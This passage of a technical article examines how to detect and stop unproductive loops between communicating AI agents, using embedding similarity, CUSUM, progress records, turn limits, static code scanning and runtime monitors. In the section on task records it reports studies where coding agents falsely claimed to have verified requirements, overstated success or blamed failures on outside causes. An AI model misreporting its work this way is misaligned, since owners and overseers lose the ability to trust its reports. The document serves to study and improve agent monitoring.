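    if count = r:  raise an alarm
```

Maiti and colleagues used a version of the rule with K = 1 and r = 3 to find repetitive conversations between their two models. They set the threshold by comparing the results with conversations they had labelled by hand. They also tried word overlap and two other text measures, but embeddings gave the clearest signal. They show the rule working on examples but give no error rates.

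*Improving LLM Reliability through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (2026) describes a similar check on a single model. The software compares a candidate reply with the model's recent replies and changes or ends it if the similarity exceeds 0.9. In a conversation between two agents, this would mean comparing messages at lags 2, 4, 6 and so on.

Some checks described as semantic don't use embeddings. *Module loop_detect*, the documentation of a software library for agents, lists a check for "semantic repetition" that ignores differences in flags, quotation marks and fallback commands when looking for repeated actions. This suits commands, because an agent can vary them in only a few ways without changing their purpose, whereas it can reword an email in far more. The library also checks whether different commands keep producing the same output, which is closer to a test of progress.

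### The eight emails

In the delivery-date example, the invented scores from earlier can serve as the emails' embeddings. They rate how much each message concerns the delivery date, acknowledgement and the checklist. Messages 1 and 2 get (5, 0, 0), messages 3, 4 and 5 get (4, 3, 0), message 6 gets (3, 4, 0), message 7 gets (1, 2, 2) and message 8 gets (0, 3, 4). The table gives the resulting cosine similarities, which are only illustrative. The last column counts consecutive hits for K = 4 and θ = 0.9.

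| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Hits in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | | | | | | | 1 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | | | | | | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | | | | | 1 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | | 2 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | | | 3 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 | | 0 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 1 |

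With r = 3, the alarm comes at message 6, after two needless emails. That is a good result, but it depends partly on a mistake, because the first of the three hits is message 4, which books the delivery. The three scores can't distinguish a request for a booking from the booking itself.

Small changes to the settings can make the detector raise the alarm too early or miss the loop. With r = 1, it raises the alarm at message 2, before the agents have agreed on a date. With r = 4, it never raises the alarm, because the checklist proposal in message 7 resets the count. With r = 3 and a threshold of 0.97, message 6 no longer counts as a hit, and the detector again misses the loop.

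A running total is harder to reset than a count. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, adds up how far each score exceeds a reference value and never lets the total fall below zero:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + sₙ − reference)

With a reference of 0.85, the total for the emails reaches 0.51 at message 6. Message 7 lowers it only to 0.39, and message 8 raises it to 0.47. So an agent that occasionally proposes something new would only delay the alarm.

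Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) used CUSUM in *Circular Reasoning* to predict when a reasoning model would get stuck in its own written reasoning. They found that the model's sentences began to repeat in meaning before they repeated word for word. A classifier scored each sentence using the model's internal activity, CUSUM kept a running total of the scores, and the alarm went off only if the total stayed above a limit for several sentences.

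Across eight models, this waiting period reduced the share of normal cases that caused an alarm from 40–62% to 24–34%, but it also reduced the share of loops predicted in time from 72–86% to 64–76%. The warnings came 37 to 51 sentences ahead on average. The method needs access to the model's internal activity, which someone who rents a model from a provider normally doesn't have.

### Cycles that a lag of 1 misses

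Suppose that after the booking, the buyer's agent keeps asking for the driver's name and the supplier's agent keeps asking for the gate code, each in new words and without answering the other. Suppose also that adjacent messages have a similarity of 0.40 and messages two places apart have a similarity of 0.95. With K = 1, the detector never registers a hit. With K = 2, every message from the third onwards is a hit, and the alarm goes off at the fifth. Comparing one pair of messages with another would also work, because each pair would contain the same two requests.

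The alternating paraphrases described earlier are easier to detect with embeddings. Their wording has a period of 2, but every version means nearly the same thing, so comparing each message with the previous one (lag 1) is enough. Longer lags are needed when the two agents repeat different things. Larger values of K catch longer cycles but give each message more chances to resemble an earlier one by accident.

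Lag 2 needs a higher threshold than lag 1 because the messages of a single person or agent tend to resemble each other. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight models simulate chats among two to eight participants and compared every pair of the first 30 messages. Similarity was higher at intervals equal to the number of participants, when the same agent spoke again. With two participants, that interval is 2, so high similarity at lag 2 can be normal.

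The simulated chats were more repetitive in meaning than real human ones with every model tested, so a threshold based on human conversations would raise too many alarms. Similarity also rose over the 30 messages. A fixed threshold therefore becomes easier to cross as a conversation goes on, even if nothing has gone wrong.

A recurrence plot shows all lags at once on a square grid, with the messages in order along both sides and a mark wherever two match. The diagonal is left out because it compares each message with itself. Dale, Duran and Coco (2018), in *Dynamic Natural Language Processing with Recurrence Quantification Analysis*, build such plots from repeated words, but their definition allows any rule for what counts as a match, including a similarity above a threshold.

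Each kind of exchange makes a different pattern on the plot. In the delivery-date example, messages 3 to 6 all match, so they form a solid block. The two agents with unanswered requests produce stripes parallel to the diagonal at distances of 2, 4, 6 and so on, which together look like a checkerboard. Gradual drift produces only a narrow band next to the diagonal, because each message resembles its neighbours but not the start of the conversation.

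Dale and colleagues also calculate numbers from the picture. The recurrence rate is the share of cells with a mark, and determinism is the share of marks that lie on diagonal lines at least two cells long. For six messages of the exchange about the driver and the gate code, 12 of the 36 cells have marks, so the recurrence rate is 0.33. All 12 marks lie on such lines, so determinism is 1, its maximum.

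A high value does not by itself indicate a fault. *A Kindergarten Story*, a children's book from 1906, had the highest determinism of the thousands of books that Dale and colleagues analysed. Productive conversations can also contain a lot of recurrence. *Visualising Conversation Structure across Time* (Angus, Watson and colleagues, 2012) plotted consultations between doctors and patients, using one colour where speakers returned to their own concepts and two where they took up each other's. In a training consultation in which the doctor reached the right diagnosis, the patient's opening account of his dizziness recurred until the end. A detector that looked only for recurrence might have interrupted the consultation.

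### IBM's test on 1,575 runs

George and colleagues, at IBM Research, tested embedding-based detection on a stock-market application in which a supervising agent passes questions to two others, which search the internet and fetch share prices. The team wrote 525 questions and ran each with three sets of instructions (poor, good and strict), for 1,575 runs in total.

They labelled 57 of the runs, or 3.6%, as bad cycles. The software's simple step limit had already stopped some of these. In the others, an agent kept repeating an action that produced information it already had.

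They compared four methods:

- The graph method counts how often one particular step calls another and flags a run if any count is unusually high.
- The call-stack method puts the steps in order of time and looks for sequences of three or more steps that recur unusually often.
- The similarity method embeds the outputs of steps that share a parent step and flags a run if any two have a cosine similarity above 0.85.
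- The hybrid applies the call-stack method first and then checks the flagged runs for similar outputs, with a threshold of 0.83.

In the results below, precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of bad cycles found. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
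| Call stack | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Similarity | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Hybrid | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

Similarity alone found 52 of the 57 bad cycles but also raised 267 false alarms, mainly because two companies' share price histories can have very similar embeddings even when the prices differ substantially. A run that fetched both histories therefore looked repetitive.

The hybrid's rates imply that it found 49 bad cycles and raised about 30 false alarms. The call-stack method alone found 50, with about 115 false alarms. Adding the similarity check therefore removed roughly three quarters of the false alarms but missed one more bad cycle.

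The hybrid method has an F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.45 for the call-stack method and 0.08 for the graph method. The abstract gives the graph method's score as the score for structural methods, which makes the hybrid look nine times as good.

Even this is probably optimistic, because the table reports the best settings found on the same 1,575 runs, and George and colleagues mention no separate test set. The study also covers only one application, whose single owner had a log of every step. The call-stack method depends on that log, and an owner whose agent corresponds with someone else's has only their own agent's side of it.

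The hybrid classified 98% of all runs correctly, but this accuracy should be read with caution because a program that never raised an alarm would have been right 96% of the time. The same caution applies to the results in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), for which members of the same team labelled two other sets of 4,275 and 894 runs. These sets included drift and missing details as well as cycles. A method trained on labelled failures reached up to 98% accuracy, and one that needs fewer labels reached 96%.

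In a later test, a detector of this kind was worse than a simple step count at telling failed runs from successful ones. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, rebuilt IBM's two stages and applied them to 660 customer-service runs, of which only 64 had succeeded. They measured how often a randomly chosen failed run got a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The rate was 0.57 for repeated tool calls, 0.66 for similar text, 0.67 for the two combined and 0.72 for the step count.

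The IBM detector may still be good at finding loops. In most of the failed runs, the agent had given up early, and only 27% of them contained any repeated calls or transitions. The rebuilt version also compared weighted word counts instead of embeddings. But an owner can't rely on a search for repetition to tell whether a task is getting done.

### When loops are rare

In the IBM data, about one run in 28 was a bad cycle. Nobody seems to have measured the share among deployed agents that correspond with each other. It may well be much lower, in which case an alarm would be much less likely to be correct.

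The hybrid found 86% of the bad cycles and raised a false alarm in about 2% of the other runs (30 of 1,518). Suppose it performed equally well on 100,000 exchanges between agents, of which one in a thousand is a loop. There would be 100 loops, and it would find 86 of them. It would also raise a false alarm in 2% of the remaining 99,900 exchanges, or 1,998. The precision would be

86 / (86 + 1,998) ≈ 4%

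The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Loops among all exchanges | Loops found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6%, as in the IBM data | 3,096 | 1,928 | 62% |
| 1% | 860 | 1,980 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 86 | 1,998 | 4% |

In the last row, half of the alarms would be correct only if the detector raised false alarms in fewer than one in 1,100 normal exchanges. Similarity alone raised false alarms in 18% of normal runs, and at that rate about 0.5% of the alarms would be correct.

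Naagarajan and Streif found the same problem with their own detector, which used the model's internal activity and distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than the rebuilt IBM detector did. They set it to flag 10% of successful runs. At that setting, a quarter of its alarms would be correct if 5% of all runs failed, but only 6% would be correct if 1% failed. They recommend using such scores to decide which runs people should review first.

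A false alarm is more likely in a long exchange because the detector runs after every message. If each message has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, independently of the others, a 200-email negotiation has an 18% chance of at least one.

Whether a precision of 4% is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If it ends the exchange, the owners lose 1,998 normal conversations to stop 86 loops. If it starts a second check, such as asking a model whether the task has advanced, each false alarm only uses the compute for that check. If the second check confirms 90% of the real loops and 5% of the false alarms, 77 loops and 100 false alarms remain, a precision of 44%. But the second check has to make different mistakes from the first, and another embedding model might well make the same mistake about the share prices.

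### Stopping a writer and a critic

Similarity can also serve as a normal stopping rule rather than an alarm. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) tested this with a writer agent that drafts an answer to a question and revises it after comments from a critic agent, for up to six rounds. The rule ends the loop when the cosine distance between consecutive drafts is below 0.06 twice in a row.

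One question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The embedding distance between successive drafts fell from 0.144 to 0.027 to 0.007, so the rule stopped the agents after round 4. By then the answer had grown from 16 words to 162. The last revision added 52 words but hardly moved the embedding, so a detector of this kind could also miss two agents that write ever longer messages about the same thing.

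Shrivastava generated six drafts for each of 60 test questions and applied every stopping rule to the same drafts, so differences between the rules can't come from chance variation in the writing. The language model that wrote and criticised the drafts also graded them from 0 to 1, and the sixth drafts averaged 0.670.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality |
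|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts stop changing in meaning | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always after three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always after the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Changes in meaning, critic's approval and a quality judge | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |

The embedding rule saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. Adding a judge that graded every draft made the agents stop sooner, but the grading cost far more than the rounds it saved. The embeddings cost almost nothing because a small model calculated them locally.

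A fixed limit of three rounds saved even more at the same quality, and the first drafts were the best. Revising didn't help on these questions, so the agents didn't need a sophisticated stopping rule. The questions had short answers, though, and longer documents might benefit more from revision. A stricter statistical test failed to confirm that either the embedding rule or the three-round limit kept quality within 0.02 of the full six rounds.

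Even when the agents could stop once the critic approved a draft, they still used all six rounds on average, apparently because the critic almost always found something else to change. This resembles the trouble correspondents have in closing an exchange.

If the invented similarities were real, Shrivastava's rule would stop the delivery-date exchange after message 5. But emails between a buyer and a supplier are only loosely comparable to a writer's drafts, where the last version can replace the others. Each email has its own function, so stopping after two similar ones may leave something undone.

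### Templates, numbers, revisions and drift

Business emails often follow a template. Two order confirmations may differ only in the product and the date, giving them a similarity close to 1. Requiring a second kind of evidence reduces these false alarms. The IBM hybrid, for example, first looked for repeated sequences of steps. Another option is to subtract the average embedding of a firm's ordinary emails, so that the comparison depends mainly on what is unusual about each one. Ko and Geiping did something similar to compare debates on different topics, but didn't test it for detecting loops.

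Changed numbers and negations cause a related problem. "We can deliver on the 14th" and "We cannot deliver on the 14th" share a subject and nearly all their wording but have opposite consequences for the buyer. Maiti and colleagues warn that embeddings may smooth over small differences, and George and colleagues leave a better comparison of number series to future work.

One remedy is to compare results as well as actions. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a tool call as a repeat only if the agent has made the same call before and received the same result. In its example, an agent has to count groups of online servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it finds as visited, so it gets the same coordinates each time, and the second and third searches count as repeats. If it had marked the server, the same search would have returned a new one and would not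 have counted as a repeat.

For emails, the equivalent would be to extract dates, amounts and yes-or-no answers and ignore a hit if any of them had changed. This would let through an email moving the delivery to the 21st, but it would also miss a loop in which two agents keep raising a penalty, because the amount changes every time.

Legitimate revision also looks repetitive. In Shrivastava's test, 80% of the distances between consecutive drafts were below the threshold of 0.06. Two agents exchanging drafts of a contract clause would probably produce similar figures while settling one phrase after another. Requiring more hits before raising an alarm helps, as it did for Duan and colleagues, but it delays the alarm in a real loop. It doesn't help if an agent working through a contract writes "Agreed, next clause please" forty times, since every message after the first is a hit. To recognize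 that progress, the detector would need a record of which clauses the agents had settled.

The detector misses drift at any lag or threshold, because drifting agents don't return to an earlier meaning that it could match. Pathak and colleagues offer a tested alternative, detectors trained on data that included drift. But these need labelled runs, and an owner whose agents rarely drift will have few examples to label.

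## Detecting missing progress

A detector can check whether the owners' tasks are progressing, rather than how alike the messages are. Computer scientists have long used a similar idea to show that loops in programs end, and much of it applies to agents.

### Ranking functions

One way to prove that a program's loop ends is to find a whole number that never drops below zero and falls on each pass. If the number starts at 12, the loop can run at most 12 times. Computer scientists call such a number a ranking function or a variant. Wiedijk (2016), in *A large routine*, credits Alan Turing with using one as early as June 1949 to show that a program for calculating factorials would stop.

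*Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) gives a more general definition. A ranking function assigns each state of a program a value from a well-founded set, and every step has to lower that value. A set is well-founded if no sequence of its values can fall forever. The whole numbers from zero upwards meet this condition, but the positive fractions don't, because one can keep halving a fraction without reaching zero.

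In a negotiation, rounding can determine whether a shrinking gap ever closes. Suppose the buyer's agent demands a late-delivery penalty of €1,000, the supplier's agent offers €200, and they halve the gap in each round. With exact fractions they would never agree, but if the gap is rounded down to whole euros, it falls from €800 to zero in ten rounds. If the agents instead kept outbidding each other by 50%, as in the dispute described earlier, the gap would grow. The change in the gap therefore distinguishes a settlement from an escalation.

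### Non-progress cycles

Some programs, such as servers, should run forever, so the useful check is whether they keep making progress, not whether they stop. Engineers can check this with a model checker called SPIN. They write a model of the system in a language called Promela, and SPIN searches the states that the model can reach for violations of a rule.

*Correctness Requirements*, a chapter of Gerard Holzmann's 1991 book on communication protocols, describes a method in which the designer marks certain states as progress. A non-progress cycle is a sequence of states that the system can repeat forever without passing through a marked one. Software can't determine which states to mark, because that depends on what the system is for. Holzmann suggests marking states where data is delivered to a receiver or a sequence number increases.

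A badly chosen progress mark hides a loop. Promela's manual page on *progress* recommends hiding loops deliberately in one case, when a designer isn't interested in endless message loss. The designer can mark each loss as progress, and the search will then pass over those sequences. If a developer marked "email sent" as progress for an agent, every semantic loop would pass the check by accident.

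A model checker finds a cycle when the system returns to an earlier state, but an agent's history grows with every message, so its full state never recurs. A monitor for live agents can instead keep a short list of open items. Because it has only the messages sent so far, it can't establish that an exchange will go on forever, but it can raise an alarm after k messages in a row that close none of the items.

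This rule has a ranking function of its own. Let n be the number of open items and c the number of messages since one last closed. Then take

R = k × n + (k − c)

A message that closes nothing raises c by 1, so R falls by 1. A message that closes an item lowers n by 1 and resets c to 0, so R falls by k − c, which is at least 1 because the alarm goes off when c reaches k. R starts at k × (n + 1), so the exchange can't run for more than that many messages without an alarm. For the forty-clause contract with k = 8, the maximum is 328 messages. The 200-email negotiation would finish without an alarm as long as the agents never took more than eight emails to settle a clause. If the agents can add items, however, R can rise and the limit no longer holds.

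### A record of the task

For agents, the list would be part of a task record containing each owner's original instruction, the items still open, the agents' commitments, and the evidence needed to close each item.

*ProCredit* (2026), a method for training agents, uses a measure close to this. A developer writes K checks on the state of the agent's environment, all of which fail at the start. Progress in state s is the share that pass:

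Φ(s) = (number of checks that pass in s) / K

In one example, an agent has to change a time and switch off two entries, Gym and Work. Reading the list passes no check, even though the tool call succeeds. Changing the time and switching off Gym each pass one check, but the task is incomplete because Work is still on. The number of failed checks, K × (1 − Φ), is a whole number that can't go below zero. It isn't quite a ranking function because it stays the same when the agent only looks something up and rises when a wrong change undoes earlier work.

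These checks use the state of the environment rather than the agent's account of it, because an agent can report success on a task it failed. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 tasks that an agent running on the model Kimi K3 had failed in a test of command-line work. The agent ended 35 of them with a final report, and each time it stated that it had verified every requirement. In three, it had noticed a discrepancy and blamed it on something outside its own work.

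*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in programming. Of the claims it catalogued, 235 (69.3%) overstated success. One agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the search page still requested 100. Both studies show that a monitor can't close an item just because an agent reports it as done. They looked only at failures or false reports, so they don't show how often an agent's report is wrong.

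*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tests how truthfully agents report their progress. A program determines the true stage of the task from the environment alone, before anything reads the model's reply, and a monitor could do the same.

In correspondence, an email can be the evidence that a step happened. "Yes, please book 14 January" is the buyer's acceptance, so a copy of the email proves that the buyer's agent accepted. But "Booked" describes something that should have happened in the supplier's order system, so the item should close only when the booking appears there.

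### The eight emails again

The delivery-date example needs a request, an offered date, an acceptance and a booking. We assume for now that a monitor can read the emails and the supplier's order system.

| Message | Item closed | Evidence | Items still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request | The email | 3 |
| 2 | Offered date | The email | 2 |
| 3 | Acceptance | The email | 1 |
| 4 | Booking | Entry in the order system | 0 |
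| 5 and 6 (re-confirmations) | None | – | 0 |
| 7 and 8 (checklist) | None | – | 0 |

After message 4 there is nothing left to close, so the monitor doesn't have to wait for k messages. It can flag message 5 immediately, or allow one acknowledgement and flag message 6. It also flags messages 7 and 8, because neither owner asked for a checklist. The change of subject that reset the embedding detector's count doesn't affect this monitor.

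The record also shows whether an exchange has finished or stalled. If message 4 reported a valve booking that wasn't in the order system, one item would stay open in the record while the agents thanked each other. The valves would then still need to be booked, and simply ending the conversation would do harm.

The record can also include things the owners want that don't appear in the emails. If the buyer's firm requires a written acknowledgement, that becomes a fifth item, and message 5 closes it. An agent that writes "Agreed, next clause please" forty times closes an item each time, so the monitor doesn't flag it.

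Items sometimes have to reopen, for example if customs holds up the valves. If reopening is allowed, the rule would miss a loop in which two agents kept cancelling and rebooking the same delivery, because every second message would close an item. A monitor can catch this loop by counting a closure as progress only if it brings the number of open items to a new low. An event outside the exchange, such as the customs delay, would reset that low.

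### Open-ended tasks and invented items

The delivery example is easy because everyone agrees on what a booking is. "Improve our relationship with this supplier" has no such endpoint. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, ranks the ways of checking an agent's work on a ladder of five levels:

1. a deterministic test, such as whether a program runs without error
2. a rule about the text, such as a required format
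3. a result in the real world, which may come late
4. another model's judgement
5. a person's approval

Macedo argues that goals of pure judgement, such as writing a novel worthy of a Nobel Prize, don't suit a self-running loop because no reproducible check can end the loop. In a public library of 50 loop designs, 70% relied mainly on the top two levels and 22% on a model's judgement. These shares probably overstate how many tasks have a clear check, since people are more likely to publish loops that work.

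Debates between agents show what happens with and without an agreed measure. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, had three agents discuss each problem for seven turns and scored the group's answer after every turn against a known solution. Their measure of progress is the change in that score:

FOCUS in round r = score after round r − score after round r − 1

The agents first agreed within two turns in 99% of cases, so most of the debate took place after they had an answer. On StrategyQA, a set of reasoning questions, 3.7% of the debates went from a wrong answer after the first round to a right one at the end, and 5.8% went from right to wrong. The other 90.5% stayed right or stayed wrong.

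On translation, 13.2% improved and 69.9% got worse. But the score measures similarity to a reference text, so the small wording changes that agents often proposed could lower it without making the translation worse. Some of the decline may therefore not be real. Experts who read 170 debates that had deteriorated found a lack of progress in 35% of them.

When agents are negotiating, their owner has no known solution to compare theirs with. For such cases, Becker and colleagues propose a judge, a language model that reads two consecutive solutions and decides whether the debate has drifted. Their judge uses the same model as the debaters. Macedo advises against letting an agent approve its own work, and a judge running on the agents' model may well rate a twelve-step checklist as useful, just as the agents do.

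Agents can also create apparent progress by inventing items to complete. If the two agents could edit the record, message 8 would add twelve steps, and a single email reviewing the first six would close half of them. By that measure, the nine-day relay between Ash and Flux would count as productive, since it yielded a finished protocol.

The simplest defence is to let only owners add items, but this is too strict for a long task, because an agent has to break the work into steps that its owner didn't list. Each of the owner's items could instead have a whole number of points, say 12, which the agent could divide among its steps without creating new points. Trivial steps would then use up points too, so the total would still reach zero. The checklist belongs to no item on either owner's list, so it would get no points. This scheme keeps the exchange finite but doesn't show that the steps were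 worth doing. Nobody seems to have tested a record of this kind on agents that correspond with each other.

### Limits on turns, time and money

A turn limit is also a ranking function, because the number of turns remaining is a whole number that falls by one each turn, whatever the agents do. For example, Shrivastava's proof that the writer and the critic always stop relies only on the cap on rounds, not on the comparison of drafts. Because the count doesn't depend on the agents' work, the limit guarantees that they stop but can't be used to detect a loop.

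The common frameworks all provide such limits. LangChain and CrewAI cap the number of iterations, and OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when an agent exceeds its maximum number of turns. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) gives LangGraph's default as 25 steps. AutoGen lets developers combine stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of messages, a token budget or a particular piece of text.

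A limit of 25 messages per exchange would stop both the needless emails in the delivery example and the unfinished contract negotiation, and the software would record the same event for both. Time and money limits have the same weakness.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends stopping an agent when it reaches a verified goal, hits a step cap (typically 20 to 50), exhausts a budget, meets an unrecoverable error, or makes no progress over the last k steps. Each condition is independent, and only the verified goal counts as success. The guide ranks the progress check as the most important safeguard after the cap, but the methods it suggests suit code better than correspondence. One looks for three identical outputs, so it misses loops in which the agents reword their messages. Another looks for edits that keep getting smaller, so it would have missed the checklist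 loop, in which the checklist grew.

The software can help by at least recording why an exchange ended. Macedo's list of end states includes success, blocked, stalled and exhausted, and 74% of the loops in the library specified their end states. An owner who finds many exchanges marked "exhausted" has a reason to read some of them.

### Searching source code for missing limits

A limit works only if it covers the whole loop. IAL-Scan, the tool presented in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, checks this before anyone runs the agent. ("IAL" stands for infinite agentic loop.) It works in four steps:

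1. It translates the source code into a common list of facts, such as model calls, tool calls, additions to the history, exits and limits. This is necessary because each framework expresses the same behaviour differently.
2. It connects these facts in a graph that shows which operation can lead to which, including links that a framework creates behind the scenes.
3. It finds the parts of the graph where execution can return to its starting point, and keeps those that call a model, use tools or make the history longer.
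4. It checks whether a limit covers that path. A cap on an inner conversation doesn't count if an outer loop can keep restarting the conversation. Nor does an exit that depends on the model's output.

One of the 68 confirmed cases is in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty answer, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the history and calls the model again. The code doesn't limit these retries, so a model that kept returning empty answers would keep receiving longer requests.

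In 14 of the 68 cases, several agents talked to each other with no limit on turns. These cases are the closest to the loops in the delivery example. The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was a retry after an error.

IAL-Scan's search itself is repeatable, but it produces many candidates. It found 340, which a language model reduced to 74 for people to review. Three runs of the complete process returned 68, 64 and 60 confirmed cases. A general coding agent given the same projects found 50 of the 68 and raised almost twice as many alerts as IAL-Scan. This comparison favours IAL-Scan because the 68 cases are the ones it had found. A review of the other methods' extra alerts found seven cases that IAL-Scan had missed.

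IAL-Scan does not search for loops that can be recognized only from what the messages mean. If both agents in the delivery example had a turn limit, even a very high one, IAL-Scan would correctly report nothing.

### Monitors that watch a running agent

A monitor can check for missing progress while an agent works. *AutoSOTA* (2026), an automated system for AI research, has a monitor that looks for signs such as repeated edits to the software environment that never lead to a successful change of state. The monitor can tell the agent to try another approach or to give up on the current one, and it also limits time and rounds. This method relies on research work having recognisable stages.

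Khan and Khan tested a more general monitor on a single agent running on Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. In the model-based version, the same model reads the agent's last three steps every two steps. It classifies the agent as on track, looping, drifting or stuck, and may add short advice to the agent's input. The abstract reports 52–62% less repetition on tasks prone to loops, and the monitor took about 11% of the running time.

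This evidence is thin. The detailed results for the 52% come from two sessions on one task, the liar paradox. Khan and Khan measured repetition as the overlap of words between consecutive steps. Messages 5 and 6 of the delivery example would score only 0.06 on this measure, so an agent that repeated itself in new words would seem to have stopped repeating itself. In a larger test with six tasks and three runs per condition, the model-based version made almost no difference to repetition on average (an effect size of +0.014, where 0 means no effect and 0.2 would still be small).

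Khan and Khan also conclude that this version improves quality on loop-prone tasks (average effect +0.37) and reduces it on structured ones (−0.29). Their results for the individual tasks don't support this. The two loop-prone tasks had effects of +0.71 and −0.82, which average −0.06, and the two structured tasks average −0.03. The quality scores also came from the same model that did the work.

A second version uses a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input and added no measurable running time. It reduced repetition in the larger test (average effect −0.65), but its training labels came from the model-based version, and the data for that test contained only three examples of an agent in trouble. On two even smaller models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, the model-based monitor intervened about once per run without improving quality on any task.

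Another warning sign appears before a loop begins. Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, studied single agents that work through a computer's command line and sometimes repeat the same or an equivalent action until they run out of time. The researchers measured the entropy of the agents' actions, which is high when the model has many plausible choices and low when one choice dominates:

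H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of choice i. Two equally likely choices give an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. Entropy moved away from its normal pattern tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition started. The software detects this by comparing recent values with values from runs that didn't loop. It uses a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one set of numbers tends to be lower than another.

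The researchers also tried two remedies: choosing words more randomly and replacing the agent's history with a summary. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a loop.

| Model | No remedy | More randomness | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Most of the loops therefore remained, even when the agents received help. Entropy also measures how predictable an agent is, not whether it is making progress. An agent working through forty similar clauses could become very predictable while settling all of them, and two agents that kept inventing projects might never become predictable enough to trigger an alarm. Neither study tested agents that talk to each other.

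## Detection when the agents have different owners

The monitor that checked the eight emails for progress could read both the emails and the supplier's order system. When the agents belong to different firms, nobody has access to both, so each owner has to judge from partial evidence whether its agent is stuck in a loop.

### What each owner can see

In the delivery-date example, both owners have all eight emails, but neither can see the other agent's instructions, schedule or budget. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that lets agents from different vendors work together, is designed to keep this separation. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an owner gets a card describing the other agent, an identifier for the task and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

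The buyer's monitor therefore can't check the order system for the booking when "Booked" arrives in message 4. It has to accept the email as provisional evidence unless the supplier has a page where customers can look up their orders.

The buyer also can't tell what triggered a message. If the supplier's agent emails on Monday to ask about the checklist, the cause may be the buyer's last email, a scheduled prompt, or a new instruction from someone at the supplier's firm. If someone did give a new instruction, ignoring Monday's email would be a mistake.

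### When to stop a two-party loop

Either owner can end a two-party loop alone by keeping its agent from replying. Knowing when to do this is hard, because an owner who cuts off a conversation that isn't a loop may lose a deal or a customer.

Let p be the probability that the exchange is a loop, C the cost of letting the loop continue, and L the loss from ignoring a correspondent who needed an answer. Stopping is worthwhile if p × C is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means

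p > L / (L + C)

Suppose the rest of the loop would cost €5 and a lost order would cost €500. The owner should then stop the exchange only if it is more than 99% sure that the agents are looping. On IBM's own data, 62% of its hybrid detector's alarms were correct, which is far below that threshold. It may therefore be sensible for an owner to let a cheap loop run.

If reading the exchange takes €2 worth of an employee's time and the employee always judges it correctly, asking the employee is worthwhile whenever p × €5 is more than €2, that is, when p is above 40%.

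The two owners usually don't risk the same loss when their agent stops replying. A supplier who ignores a customer risks the next order, but a buyer risks little by not answering a supplier's thanks, so it is often better for the buyer's agent to stop first.

### A ring of three

With three agents, the loop can include messages that one of the owners never sees. Suppose the supplier uses a carrier whose agent writes directly to customers, and the buyer's agent has instructions to send everything about deliveries to the supplier. These emails are invented too.

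| No. | From → to | Email | Owner who can't see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Buyer → supplier | Is the delivery on the 14th still on track? | Carrier |
| R2 | Supplier → carrier | Our customer is asking about Thursday's valves. Could you update them directly? | Buyer |
| R3 | Carrier → buyer | The valves are on schedule. Will someone be there to receive them? | Supplier |
| R4 | Buyer → supplier | Our warehouse team will be there. Please let the carrier know. | Carrier |
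| R5 | Supplier → carrier | The customer has staff ready. Could you settle the details with them? | Buyer |
| R6 | Carrier → buyer | All settled for Thursday. Can you confirm that your team is ready to unload? | Supplier |
| R7 | Buyer → supplier | Yes, the team is ready. Could you pass that on? | Carrier |

The first five emails are useful. R3 answers the buyer's question, and R5 answers the carrier's. R6 is another request for the answer in R5, and the ring can continue indefinitely from there.

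The buyer sees R1, R3, R4, R6 and R7, but not R2 or R5, which connect its emails to the carrier's. Its thread with the supplier contains only sent emails and its thread with the carrier only received ones, so a detector that examines each correspondent separately would find no exchange. A limit on replies to each sender wouldn't help either, because no agent in the ring answers the firm that wrote to it.

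The supplier and the carrier have the same problem, but each is missing different emails. In a ring of n agents, two owners can see each email, so each owner sees 2/n of the traffic, which is two thirds with three agents and a fifth with ten.

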